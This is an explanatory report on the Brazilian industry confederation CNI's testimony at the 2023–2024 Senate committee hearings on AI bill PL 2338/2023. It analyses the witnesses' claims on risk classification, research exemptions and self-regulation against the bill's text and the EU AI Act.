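# The Brazilian industry confederation (CNI) at the Senate hearings on AI regulation, 2023–2024

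## The bill, the Senate committee and the hearings before July 2024

The Confederação Nacional da Indústria (CNI, the National Confederation of Industry) represents Brazilian industry nationally. Its members are the industry federations of the 26 states and the Federal District, which bring together the employers' unions of each branch of industry. CNI therefore represents employers of every kind, from steelmakers to small clothing workshops, and technology firms are only a small part of its constituency. It also runs SENAI, an industrial training service founded in 1942 that teaches trades and does applied research for factories. SENAI is funded largely by a compulsory levy on industrial payrolls.

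In 2024 CNI spoke at least twice before the Senate committee preparing Brazil's law on artificial intelligence. Jefferson Gomes, SENAI's director of technology and innovation, represented the confederation on 1 July, and Christina Aires did so on 4 September. The committee was considering PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill), which had by then gone through several versions.

### The committee and its hearings

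The bill began with a commission of jurists that the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up in 2022 under the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva. Pacheco used most of the jurists' draft in the bill he presented in 2023. The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes (2024), recounts in his report that on 15 August 2023, at Pacheco's request, the Senate created a temporary committee to examine the bill. The committee, called the Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil (CTIA), took charge of every AI bill in the Senate, ten of them by mid-2024. It had 120 days to finish and had used up two extensions by June 2024.

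Carlos Viana, of the Podemos party, presided over the committee. Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, was vice-president and by his own account chaired most of the hearings. Eduardo Gomes, as rapporteur, wrote the committee's report and proposed its text. He was the person to convince for anyone who wanted different wording, because a report approved by the committee would go to the full Senate without passing through other committees.

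Public hearings let a committee collect evidence and opinion. A senator requests a hearing on a subject, the committee invites speakers, and stenographers record what they say. In the 2023 series, each speaker had up to ten minutes, and the chair also read out questions from citizens. Nobody votes on a speaker's proposals, and only a senator can file an amendment. Senator Laércio Oliveira, who had filed almost 30, described the usual process in Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of the 18 June meeting. Someone who knows the subject takes an idea to a senator's office, and if the senator likes it, it becomes an amendment for the rapporteur to consider.

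### From the jurists' draft to the rapporteur's report

Pacheco's bill had 45 articles. It gave rights to people affected by AI systems, sorted the systems by risk, and imposed duties on the companies that make or use them, with the heaviest duties for high-risk systems.

Pontes wanted a shorter bill, and after the 2023 hearings he proposed Amendment No. 1, which would have replaced the whole text with 22 articles. It would have measured risk by the probability and impact of harm and let the federal government choose the regulator. His main argument to the committee was that the law would become obsolete, because a use that is high-risk today may be medium- or low-risk tomorrow and Congress cannot rewrite a statute fast enough to keep up.

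Senator Gomes presented a third version, a preliminary text, on 24 April 2024. According to the minutes of that meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), anyone could send suggestions until 8 May. Gomes said he wanted a minimum consensus and spoke of a "living law" that could change with the technology. Pontes argued at the same meeting that not using AI was a greater risk for Brazil than using it.

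Gomes's June report proposed a full replacement for the bill (a *substitutivo*). He built it on Pacheco's version and took only the general principles from Amendment No. 1. He kept the classification by risk, the assessments and the sanctions. For civil liability, he applied the ordinary rules of the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code instead of the strict liability the jurists had wanted for high-risk systems. The copy of his report on the legal news site Migalhas may be slightly older than the version he brought to the committee on 18 June, because it lists only six amendments to the bill, while senators that day spoke of dozens.

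### The rules that CNI would later dispute

The scope of the June text is wide. Article 1 covers the design, development, use and governance of AI systems in Brazil, and the definition takes in any machine-based system that infers from data how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Three things fall outside:

- use by an individual for purely private, non-economic ends
- systems solely for national defence
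- research, development and testing of systems that are not on the market

The bill does not exempt industrial processes. Software that predicts when a pump will fail comes under the same law as software that ranks job applicants, though with lighter duties.

Article 12 requires both the developer of a system and the company that deploys it to make their own preliminary assessment of its level of risk before it goes on sale or into use. They must keep the record for five years whatever the result. The central authority can reclassify the system after giving notice and hearing the company's defence. A high-risk result brings further duties, including testing, documentation, automatic logs and an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the system's effects on fundamental rights. The same article lets sector regulators simplify or waive the preliminary assessment, so the amount of work it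 would mean for an ordinary factory depended on rules that had not yet been written.

Most of the bans in article 13 have little to do with manufacturing. They cover harmful subliminal techniques, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring by the state, material showing the sexual abuse of children, the prediction of crime from personality or past behaviour, and autonomous weapons. The article also bans live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for police and courts. The weapons ban could affect the defence industry, but its scope is unclear because article 1 already exempts systems solely for national defence.

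Article 14, which lists high-risk uses in thirteen entries, is much more relevant to CNI's members. One entry covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal, the allocation of tasks and the monitoring of workers, which any large employer might automate. Another covers safety devices in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity networks, but only where a failure could injure people and interrupt essential services. The list also includes autonomous vehicles in public spaces, again only where they pose a relevant physical risk. The entry on education includes systems that decide who gets into vocational training or that assess students, so it could apply to SENAI's schools.

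Under article 15, regulators could also add new uses to the list after weighing the probability and severity of harm, relying on at least one of twelve criteria. Some of these were broad, such as large-scale use or a significant effect on a vulnerable group. Article 16 limited this power. Regulators would first have to consult the public and study the new rule's impact, and sector regulators could also declare particular uses not to be high-risk. Viana had proposed deleting the equivalent power from Pacheco's bill. Gomes refused, arguing that new applications appear faster than Congress can legislate. Pontes had started from the same observation but concluded that the statute should not fix risk levels at all.

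The SIA, the national system for AI regulation and governance, would handle enforcement (articles 40 to 43). It brings together a central authority designated by the federal executive, the existing sector regulators and a cooperation council. Sector regulators keep their powers in their own fields and are not subordinate to the central authority, but it issues general binding rules and has full powers over any activity that lacks its own regulator. Much of manufacturing has no equivalent of Anatel, the telecoms regulator, so many of CNI's members would probably answer directly to the central authority.

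Pacheco's bill allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's turnover in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infraction. Gomes lists administrative sanctions among the features he kept. He also let regulators count a company's voluntary adherence to a code of good practice in its favour when setting a penalty.

### Who spoke in 2023

The committee held ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023. The Senado Federal's official records of three of them list all the speakers: *Resultado da 9ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023), *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023) and *Resultado da 14ª Reunião Semipresencial da CTIA* (2023).

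| Date | Subject | Where the speakers came from |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Models of regulation, including regulated self-regulation | Anatel; the data protection authority ANPD; the national mint; the Brazil–Canada Chamber of Commerce; the software association Abes; the University of Coimbra |
| 26 October | Central aspects of AI regulation | The Ministry of Justice; the National Council of the Public Prosecutor's Office; two universities; the internet association Abranet; the competition-law institute Ibrac; the AI association A2IA; the institutes Lapin, Iris and iStart |
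| 1 November | Industry, agriculture, the public sector, finance and the courts | A São Paulo teaching hospital; the financial technology group Zetta; A2IA; the business school Ibmec; the Rio IT association Assespro-RJ; the industrial development agency ABDI; the governance network RGB; the National Council of Justice |

CNI spoke at none of these, nor is it among the speakers of 25 October. Its absence on 1 November is the most striking, because industry was part of that day's subject. The speaker on factories was Bruno Jorge Soares of ABDI, an agency under the federal ministry for industry. According to the hearing transcript, Senado Federal's *14ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he said that Brazilian manufacturers used AI only in isolated cases and that most of them, especially small firms, had not yet put their data in order. ABDI's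 surveys suggested that just 2% had reached "Industry 4.0", the stage at which connected machines and data run production. He therefore argued that regulation needed to be accompanied by funding, with incentives and support for research. Soares was a government official arguing for industrial policy, so his remarks cannot be taken as CNI's position.

The hearings did cover other business concerns. On 26 October Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac described two camps, one that wanted only principles for the time being and one that wanted specific rights and duties. She also criticised Pacheco's bill for sorting systems by risk but giving people the same rights against all of them. The June text instead grants some rights against every system, such as the right to know that one is dealing with AI, and keeps the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review for systems that are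 high-risk or have significant legal effects. It is impossible to tell from the text whether her ten-minute statement influenced that change.

CNI probably did not speak at any of the ten hearings of 2023, but this is unproven. *A Construção da Governança Algorítmica no Brasil*, a master's dissertation by Ana Luíza de Oliveira Gomes (University of Brasília, 2026), has the broadest list of speakers. It covers those ten hearings and four from July to September 2024, and names 104 speakers, 89 of them guests from outside Congress. None is listed under CNI. Jefferson Gomes is listed under SENAI, and a director of FIESP, the São Paulo industry federation, is listed under FIESP. But the list omits Christina Aires, who spoke at one of the hearings it covers, on 4 September 2024. The total also looks low, because Senator Gomes counted 80 speakers by 1 November 2023. Unless he counted some people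 twice, that would leave only nine new guests for the four hearings of 2024.

CNI could also express its views through business coalitions, which wrote letters about the bill in 2023 and May 2024. Senator Gomes thanks some thirty organisations by name in his June report. CNI is not one of them, but the list ends with "among other entities", so the omission is only weak evidence that CNI was not involved.

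The dissertation is more useful on what people talked about. Ana Luíza Gomes analysed the transcripts, about 1.4 million characters, with IRaMuTeQ, a free program for text statistics. It cuts a text into segments of around 40 words, divides them step by step into groups with similar vocabulary, and uses a chi-square test to pick out the words most typical of each group. The largest of the five resulting groups, with 35.5% of the material, centres on technology, Brazil, companies and innovation. The next, with 33.1%, centres on systems, risk, governance and transparency. The rest consists of parliamentary courtesies, formalities and colloquial talk.

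She interprets the two large groups as the two sides of the central controversy, promoting AI versus protecting people from it. This is plausible as a description of the subjects discussed, but it cannot show what each speaker wanted. A speaker who thinks the high-risk list is too long will say "risk" as often as one who thinks it is too short, and CNI's witness spoke about that list in July 2024.

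By her count, 47% of the speakers came from the public sector, 28% from the third sector and 25% from the private sector. Women made up 26.9%, and only 4.8% spoke for Indigenous people, Black people, workers or artists. From this she concludes that a technical elite dominated and that the process lacked democratic legitimacy. But the 25% understates business's share, because she counts SENAI and several employers' and trade associations as third sector. In comparing the legal texts, she also wrongly marks the jurists' strict liability for high-risk systems as "kept" in the committee's version, when the June report had dropped it.

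### The meeting of 18 June 2024

By the 16th meeting, Viana was losing patience. The committee would expire in August and he wanted a vote before the July recess, but new objections had delayed the report three weeks in a row. He complained that groups that had already spoken at hearings had submitted 40 amendments, and asked what could justify 40 or 50 more. Fabiano Contarato, of the Workers' Party, agreed that ten hearings with more than 80 guests were enough.

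Pontes answered that those hearings had dealt with Pacheco's bill, and that the committee was now considering a different text. Many sectors were unhappy with the new text, and he offered to chair a final round of hearings on it. Oliveira backed him and saw no reason to hurry. Marcos Rogério, who had filed his own requests for more debate, praised the rapporteur for not being too attached to his report.

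According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Viana conceded both points. He announced further public hearings and a new period for amendments, which he hoped would be the last. He also urged the senators to vote on the report within three weeks.

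## Jefferson Gomes's testimony on risk classification, 1 July 2024

The extra hearings began on Monday 1 July 2024. Pontes had wanted five, but Viana cut them to three, all in one week, with a possible vote at the end. Pontes chaired the first, on how the June text sorts AI systems by risk: the preliminary assessment, the bans, the high-risk list and the criteria for extending it. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), seven people spoke for up to ten minutes each. Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes spoke fourth, representing CNI.

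Pontes introduced Gomes by his SENAI title. The official summary, Senado Federal's *Resultado da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), gives him the same post at CNI, after a correction that afternoon, and lists his slides among the meeting's files. Gomes also teaches at ITA, the aeronautical engineering school where Pontes studied, and coordinates IAsmin, a research network on AI for manufacturing. He thanked Pontes for creating the network's centre while science minister. IAsmin was his main example of work that the bill would block, so he was defending his own research as well as CNI's members.

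### The case for adopting AI early

Jefferson Gomes began by agreeing with all of Pontes's opening remarks, which had called for a law based on principles and for risk tables that a committee could update. This was the closest he came to a position on risk classification. He did not mention Amendment No. 1, Pontes's alternative text. He also agreed with Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the legal AI startup Talisman, about the obstacles facing new companies, and said he would therefore talk about established industry.

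His argument started from demography. He said that people over 65 now outnumber children under five and that the birth rate in his home state of Santa Catarina had fallen to 0.8, though he gave no source for that figure. He argued that an older population will need AI to help with daily life. He also said that people who live longer go through more phases as consumers, perhaps four to eight in a lifetime, so factories must be able to switch quickly between products, which he considered impossible without AI.

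He then asked where Brazil could compete. He said he was speaking for 247,000 industrial companies with more than five employees. These companies do not build AI infrastructure and are unlikely to design chips, and three or four places in the world develop the leading applications. Everyone else, including Brazilian farms, factories and service companies, can at best be a "pioneer user". He argued that companies become more competitive the earlier they adopt AI, so a law that slows adoption would hurt Brazil in the only role open to it.

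One of his examples was a company in Santa Catarina that he described as the world's largest maker of gear components for starter motors. It has excellent machines, staff and suppliers, but he expected its product to disappear within five years. He thought the company would use AI instead of consultants to find the new business it would need. Another example came from a SENAI centre in Rio Grande do Sul that works on digital agriculture. Farm owners there are in their seventies and eighties and cannot find people willing to work in the fields, so manufacturers, including New Holland, have developed autonomous tractors.

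The argument is reasonable, but it is mostly about why AI is useful, which few supporters of the bill denied. Gomes also weakened it when he said that projects with the World Economic Forum had shown three obstacles to adoption: poorly trained people, poor organisation, and chief executives aged 45 to 55 who did not grow up with digital technology. Soares of ABDI had given the committee a similar diagnosis in 2023. None of these obstacles is legal, though a strict law could still make adoption harder.

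### Would the bill have blocked his projects?

Jefferson Gomes made his strongest claim about the IAsmin network. Pointing to a slide, he said the bill's logic would block every technology project on it, along with the whole sequence of mapping, platforms, proofs of concept and technology transfer. The transcript does not name the projects. Slides from IPT, the São Paulo technological research institute that hosts the network, list the network's research themes: maintenance, cybersecurity, autonomous robots and machine tools, supply-chain integration, real-time monitoring, and digital twins (computer models that mirror a physical machine or plant).

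The June text would not have blocked this research, because article 1 exempts work on systems that are not yet on the market. Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, thanked the senators for that distinction the next day, though he had many criticisms of the text. Once a system went on sale or into use, the preliminary assessment would apply, but the company would not need permission.

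He gave two more examples when Pontes invited closing remarks. One of his doctoral students had built a robot that works beside people, monitors their pupils, sweat and heartbeat, and slows down when they become nervous. Another had used cameras and machine learning to check car welds. The table compares his examples with the June text.

| Example | Likely treatment under the June text |
|---|---|
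| IAsmin research before it reaches the market | Exempt |
| Weld inspection or fault prediction in a working factory | Preliminary assessment and general duties |
| Software that helps the gear maker find a new business | Preliminary assessment and general duties |
| Autonomous tractor | High-risk only in public spaces, and only if it poses a relevant physical risk |
| Robot that responds to a worker's stress | Possibly high-risk once in use |

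The robot, which infers fear from someone's pulse, comes close to two entries on the high-risk list: the monitoring of workers, and certain biometric systems for recognising emotions. Its purpose is to make work safer, so an engineer might well resent the extra duties. But Jefferson Gomes told the story to reassure citizens who had sent in worries about AI and crime, and he supported some kind of review before use, in effect, by citing the project's ethics committee approval and its study of its own risks as reasons for reassurance.

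Gomes used the weld example to show how fast the field moves. He said the student had used eight algorithms and that more than 35 were now available. That is a good reason not to name algorithms in a statute, but the June text classified systems mainly by use, and checking a weld is the same use whichever algorithm does it.

A narrower version of his claim is more plausible. IPT describes proofs of concept and pilot plants as part of the network's purpose, and BNamericas' *Industrial conglomerates join forces on Brazil AI manufacturing project* names Bosch, Braskem, Klabin, Siemens, Siemens Energy and Stellantis as partners. If one of them tries out a system on a working production line, it is not clear whether the exemption would treat this as testing or as use. A cautious legal department might therefore delay the trial, which would be a real setback, though a much smaller one than a ban.

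### The 37 countries and the 3-gigawatt data centre

Near the end of his testimony, Jefferson Gomes showed a map of 37 countries that he said were working on AI rules, and called Brazil "by far" the most restrictive. He did not explain how he had measured restrictiveness, and he did not separate laws in force from proposals, even though Brazil's own text was still a bill.

Rodrigo Scotti, of the Brazilian AI association Abria, gave Gomes the best support that day. Scotti cited a count by the Rio institute ITS of 39 obligations in the European Union's AI Act and at least 69 in the Brazilian text. This suggests a heavier burden, but the count gives a record-keeping duty the same weight as an outright ban, and it covers only one of the 37 comparisons.

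Two days later, Ivo Mósca of Febraban, the banking federation, reached the opposite conclusion. He said the federation had compared the text with the rules of several countries and found it consistent with the best international practice. He also thought the high-risk section was balanced. Banks had reasons to be content, since the text left them under the Central Bank, their existing supervisor, and the high-risk list no longer included credit scoring. Most manufacturers had no comparable regulator. Business groups were divided, and the two testimonies leave the ranking unproven.

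Jefferson Gomes also cited the B20, the business forum of the G20 countries, which Brazil was hosting that year. He said a mapping of its members' concerns about AI had shown adoption to be the least problematic area, so it made no sense for Brazil to restrict it. But B20 Brasil's *Posicionamento do B20 para AI* recommends that countries align their rules more closely through a risk-based approach. A Brazilian law that sorted systems by risk would fit that advice well, unless it was unusually strict.

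Gomes said a single new data centre with Nvidia chips could draw 3 gigawatts, more than 1% of Brazil's generating capacity. The country had a little over 200 gigawatts at the time, so the percentage was right, at about 1.5%. But 3 gigawatts was far too high for an ordinary data centre in 2024, and he named no actual project. He wanted to show that Brazil, with its ample electricity, could host such centres, and that restricting AI would be an illogical way to attract them. The link to risk classification is weak, because the bill's duties fall on those who develop or deploy AI systems, not on data centres themselves. A centre where companies train models would be more affected, mainly by the bill's separate copyright rules.

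### What compliance could cost

Other speakers made a better case for Gomes's concern than he did. Costa-Ribeiro objected that article 12 required an assessment whatever the risk, even for a model that tells cats from dogs. He predicted that engineers would spend at least 30% of their time explaining their work, but offered no evidence for the number. He also feared that under article 15 a regulator could declare a system high-risk just because it reached a large number of people.

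Patricia Peck, a lawyer on the national cybersecurity committee, added that companies invest in AI for the medium and long term. If the authorities later moved a system into a higher category, the owner would face new costs or might even have to stop using it. A right to be heard first would not remove that uncertainty. She also identified the one ban that might affect factories, article 13's ban on live biometric identification. Its exceptions dealt with public security, and the text did not make clear whether they covered private guards or the drones that watch the perimeter of farms and industrial plants. Most of a factory site is closed to the public, so the ban would probably matter only at the site's edges.

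On 2 July Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, the federation of IT companies, warned that governance could cost more than the AI project itself. Small companies might have to hire outside specialists for an impact assessment and then keep paying for monitoring. Article 32 referred to a guarantee of up to ten years, and Meira asked which version it would cover when software changes every day. These objections are the most convincing because they concern work that companies would have to repeat, and a small car parts supplier has fewer people to do it than Stellantis.

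Costa-Ribeiro overstated the fines when he described them as R$50 million or 2% of turnover, whichever was greater. In Pacheco's bill, R$50 million was the ceiling. If the June text kept that formula, a factory with a turnover of R$10 million could pay at most R$200,000 per infraction, and only companies with a turnover above R$2.5 billion could be fined the full R$50 million.

On 2 July, Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, gave the most direct answer to the panel. She rejected the claim that the preliminary assessment amounted to prior censorship, saying that it establishes a system's level of risk and does not by itself prevent anyone from developing or using the system (Senado Federal, *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). She cited a European Commission study's estimate that only 5% to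 15% of systems would be high-risk. For those, the extra cost would be close to zero in sectors that already had similar obligations and 5% to 10% elsewhere. She also pointed to the bill's section on incentives for small companies and startups.

Her numbers are more useful than anything Jefferson Gomes said about cost, but they are for Europe. Brazil's list of high-risk systems was different, and its regulators could extend it, so nobody at the hearings could say how many Brazilian factories would have such systems.

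### Ana Bialer's article-by-article comments

Jefferson Gomes cited no article of the bill in his main statement or closing remarks, although the hearing was about risk classification. He mentioned a white paper that he attributed to CNI and 650 business leaders, but did not say which provisions it proposed changing.

Ana Bialer spoke immediately after him for the Movimento Brasil Competitivo, a separate business group. She also sat on the advisory council of the data protection authority, but said she was not speaking for it. Unlike several of the others, she accepted classification by risk as a choice the legislators had already made, and she proposed specific corrections:

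- The text should set out its levels of risk clearly and state that low-risk systems fall outside the heavier rules.
- Article 13 should ban the development of systems for prohibited purposes, without catching any system that someone might misuse. She compared this to a knife, which its maker does not design for murder.
- Article 14 should have structured exceptions. The Brazilian text let a company ask for its system to be taken off the high-risk list, but gave the authorities no criteria for deciding.

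For the last point she relied on the European law, which exempts some systems even when their field of use is on the high-risk list. Her examples were systems that perform a purely procedural task, improve work a person has already done, detect patterns in decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for a later decision. She applied these exemptions to the courts, but they would have mattered just as much to CNI's members. The June list covered recruitment, where a program that only files job applications is very different from one that rejects candidates.

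She also credited the rapporteur with requiring regulators to weigh both the probability and the severity of harm before adding new high-risk uses. Her request to narrow article 13 is open to question, since a rule aimed only at developers could exempt someone who deliberately uses an ordinary system for a prohibited purpose. Still, her ten-minute testimony was specific enough for a senator to draft an amendment from it, while Jefferson Gomes conveyed industry's worry but said little about what to change.

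The others went further than Bialer. Marcelo Almeida of the software association Abes and Felipe França of Conselho Digital, which represents internet companies, preferred to build on PL 21/2020, a shorter bill that the lower house had already passed. Costa-Ribeiro thought existing civil and consumer law was enough for now. Jefferson Gomes, representing CNI, endorsed his colleagues' concerns about restrictions but did not adopt their remedies.

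### Who was invited

Pontes told the hearing he had heard complaints that he was inviting only large companies. "Of course not," he said, pointing to Costa-Ribeiro as a representative of startups and adding that the hearings were open to everyone. Scotti had also founded a startup, and many of Abria's more than 650 companies were startups.

This answers the complaint about size, but the panel was still one-sided. All seven speakers wanted the text loosened or substantially rewritten, and no trade union, consumer group or digital rights organisation spoke. Pontes closed by noting the speakers' almost unanimous agreement, which was to be expected given who was chosen, and said he would adjust the text accordingly if he were the rapporteur. He also said he hoped Senator Gomes was following, which suggests that the rapporteur was not in the room.

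The next two hearings had a broader range of speakers. Guedes and Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil both thanked Senator Alessandro Vieira for getting civil society groups added to the programme of 2 July, which also included the trade union federation CUT and the bar association. The speakers on 3 July included Google, Febraban and the singer Marisa Monte. According to that day's transcript, Senado Federal's *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Viana said the three hearings had made room for every guest proposed for the five originally planned, and nobody had been disinvited. Senator Gomes added that anyone who complained of a lack of access would have trouble proving it.

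CNI had no speaker on either day, but it had another chance to contribute. On 2 July, Senator Gomes said he had asked his advisers to contact everyone who had taken part and ask whether they had more to add. Viana still planned to hold the vote on Thursday, 4 July.

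## Christina Aires's testimony on self-regulation, 4 September 2024

On 4 July Senator Gomes read out changes to his June text, and the committee did not vote. Viana set the vote for 9 July, when the committee postponed it again. The Senate's log of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), shows only four new amendments between then and 4 September, when the committee held a hearing on self-regulation and good practice at Pontes's request.

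Christina Aires Correa Lima de Siqueira Dias, a specialist lawyer at CNI, spoke last of the five guests. She represented CNI's president, Ricardo Alban, according to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). Her testimony is the most detailed that CNI is known to have given the committee, although she cited no article of the bill by number. The result sheet, Senado Federal's *Resultado da 22ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), lists no slides from her. Some of her testimony was provisional because CNI was still discussing possible solutions with its sectors to see whether they were right, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024).

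Aires started from the point that AI is already ordinary software in factories. Many systems connect one machine to another, handle no personal data and never interact with a person. She feared that new governance duties for these systems would make Brazilian industry less competitive and could even deindustrialise the country. The duties might also hurt the people the law was meant to protect, because industry uses some of this software to make products safe for consumers.

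### Development before a system reaches the market

Aires objected to article 1 covering the conception and development of AI systems, and wanted duties to apply only once a system reached the market. She said that people were confusing whether to regulate with when the duties should begin. She quoted CNI's innovation director, presumably Jefferson Gomes, as saying that if duties applied earlier, he would have to sit down to program with a regulator at his side.

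The June text already exempted research, testing and development, but Senator Gomes had limited the exemption to work that kept an exclusively scientific purpose. A company that builds an inspection system to sell may not meet that condition, though a university laboratory easily can. Aires asked for the exemption to cover the development of every system before it goes on the market, a much more precise request than anything Jefferson Gomes had said in July.

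The EU AI Act supports her on this point. Its article 2(6) excludes systems made and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development on any system, including a commercial one, before it goes on the market or into service. The Brazilian exemption combined the two, so research, testing and development were exempt only if they had a scientific purpose. But article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so even the European wording would not automatically exempt a trial on a working production line.

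Aires overstated the contrast when she said that Europe leaves conception and development unregulated. In Europe, the maker of a high-risk system must check the training data and write technical documentation before selling it, which it can only do during development. Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer who spoke before her and cited article 2(8), was more careful. He accepted that developers must keep the rules in mind from the start, but he thought it made no sense to punish them for errors that testing is supposed to reveal.

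On 4 July, the rapporteur had singled out CNI's concern about development as a point that needed an agreement, according to that day's transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). He complained that Brazil was turning its factories into assemblers of foreign parts because it had no policy to promote its own technology. But in the same meeting he rejected nearly all the amendments to the bill's opening articles, including those on its scope, arguing that the provisions had to stay broad to protect rights adequately.

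IAB's *Parecer*, an opinion on the July text by the Brazilian lawyers' institute, helps explain the purpose of that protection. IAB agreed with industry that the law should regulate how people use the technology, but it also wanted to strengthen the rule that systems aimed at vulnerable groups must suit them at every stage of the systems' life cycle. It asked for limits on data use as well, because combining data from several systems creates new data about people. Developers make many of the choices these proposals concern long before a product goes on sale, and those choices may be hard to undo. IAB also quotes the July text as banning both the development and use of prohibited systems. Taken literally, Aires's exemption would have let a company legally build such a system as long as it had not yet put it on the market.

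### Lighter rules for Brazilian innovation

Aires also wanted the bill to include the incentives in Brazil's Innovation Law, a 2004 statute that encourages companies, universities and public bodies to develop technology together. Institutions covered by that law would get more flexible rules under the AI bill. She was thinking of technology that Brazilian innovation centres develop for Brazilian problems. One example was public university projects in which students solve problems brought by companies, which CNI supports through its institute IEL. She said such projects also help keep skilled graduates in the country.

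Aires based her legal argument on articles 218 and 219 of the Constitution, which require the state to promote science, technology and innovation. She said they make the innovation market part of the national heritage, although article 219 refers to the domestic market. She added that social rights cost money. She argued that a law that grants rights but kills the innovation that generates jobs and taxes would therefore conflict with the Constitution.

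This is a fair argument for public support, but it does not show which duties the bill should drop. The June text already required the federal executive to write simplified rules for two cases, open standards and "national promotion" (*fomento nacional*). It did not define national promotion, so CNI could have asked for a definition tied to the Innovation Law.

A general exemption would be harder to defend. Software that rejects job applicants unfairly does the same harm whether a Brazilian university or a foreign company wrote it. Aires mentioned that Brazil complains to the World Trade Organization about other countries' regulatory barriers, and easier rules for Brazilian technology might bring similar complaints against Brazil.

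### Which systems the law should cover

Aires accepted regulation by risk as logical and proportionate, but she found the bill's levels of risk unclear. She wanted the bill to cover only high-risk systems, which she considered a minority. This would mean removing the duties and rights that apply at every level of risk, including those in article 5. She thought the duties for high-risk systems should be general enough to last, with sector regulators filling in the details according to use, type of system and company size.

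If Congress kept the lists of risky uses, Aires wanted them to be exhaustive, so regulators would lose their power under article 15 to add new ones. She also wanted a list of uses that are not high-risk, modelled on article 6 of the EU act. Companies would make the preliminary assessment required by article 12 only when these lists left doubt.

European law supports only part of this testimony. Article 6(3) of the EU act contains the exceptions Ana Bialer described in July for listed systems that pose no significant risk. These exceptions never apply to systems that profile people, and a company that relies on one of the exceptions must document its reasoning before selling the system. The act imposes no general duty to record a preliminary assessment for systems that clearly fall outside the list, so Aires and Prado were right that the Brazilian text was stricter on this point.

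But the European list is not exhaustive, since the Commission can add uses to it. The act also covers more than high-risk systems. It bans some practices, requires certain chatbots and deepfakes to be identified as AI, and regulates general-purpose models. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, July 2026, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force").

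The Brazilian text had also moved some way towards article 6(3). Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association in Washington, welcomed wording in article 14 that excluded systems that are not decisive for an outcome or for access to an essential service, but she wanted it to be clearer. The consumer institute Idec (2024) had taken the opposite view in May, calling the exceptions in article 14 of the April text a critical point. It also wanted credit scoring on the high-risk list and strict, joint liability for all AI systems. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and several allied groups also criticised the April text's approach to risk that month and asked for more bans.

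Aires's request for exhaustive lists is hard to reconcile with the rest of her argument. She warned that a statute cannot keep up with a technology whose uses sometimes change every week, but a closed list in a statute would have the same problem. Senator Gomes had already given this reason for letting regulators add to the list.

Limiting the law to high-risk systems would also leave out some everyday problems. IAB pointed out that companies and public bodies use telephone chatbots on a large scale, which makes things harder for people with hearing impairments. Such a chatbot may never count as high-risk, but a deaf customer may still need to reach a human.

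Prado argued more fully than Aires against assessing everything. He expected AI to be in practically all software soon, so companies would need a whole department to assess their everyday tools and store the paperwork. He said Brazil's data protection law already has duties for high-risk processing without requiring a formal, stored assessment of every use. But under Aires's version, the company itself would decide whether there was any doubt. If it wrongly saw none, the authority would have no record showing why.

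### A system that inspects parts

Suppose a supplier sells a car parts factory a camera system that detects scratches and cracks. The system photographs only the parts, stores no personal data and sends defective parts to a separate tray. The middle column of the table below combines the June text with the changes Senator Gomes described in July.

| Stage | Text before the committee | CNI's proposals |
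|---|---|---|
| Development and testing | Exempt only if the purpose remains exclusively scientific, which is doubtful for a commercial product | Exempt |
| Before sale or use | Supplier and factory each assess the risk and keep the record for five years, unless a regulator simplifies or waives this | No assessment, since the level of risk is not in doubt |
| In use | No high-risk duties, but the general principles and the rights in article 5 apply | Outside the AI law, though consumer and liability law still apply |
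| If views of the risk change | The authority can reclassify the system, and regulators can add the use to the high-risk list | Only a new law can make the use high-risk |

For a single system the difference is fairly small. The factory would have to keep a written record of why the camera is low-risk. The rights in article 5 would rarely matter, because the system makes no decisions about people. But a plant with forty such systems would need forty records, and its suppliers would need their own. This repetition is the best argument for CNI's position, and a simple form for common industrial uses could remove most of this work.

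If the factory also used the camera to measure how fast each operator works, it would then be monitoring workers, which the June text listed as high-risk. CNI's proposals would not necessarily change that, because Aires did not ask for any particular use to be removed from the list.

A system that uses no personal data can still cause harm. If the camera misses cracks in brake discs, drivers could die. That risk does not appear to put the system on the high-risk list, so under either version the main protection would come from product safety and liability law.

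### Self-regulation and the choice of regulator

Self-regulation was the official subject of the hearing but took up little of Aires's statement. She supported regulated self-regulation, in which companies draw up and apply rules under a public regulator's supervision. Companies would report new uses, regulators would raise their concerns, and the two sides would adjust the rules case by case. She asked that the bill state more explicitly where this would apply.

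In July, Senator Gomes had already expanded the provision on self-regulation (article 40 in the new numbering). He accepted amendments by Izalci Lucas and Vanderlan Cardoso that let companies adopt internationally recognised standards and certification as part of self-regulation. Sector authorities would be able to accredit the certifiers.

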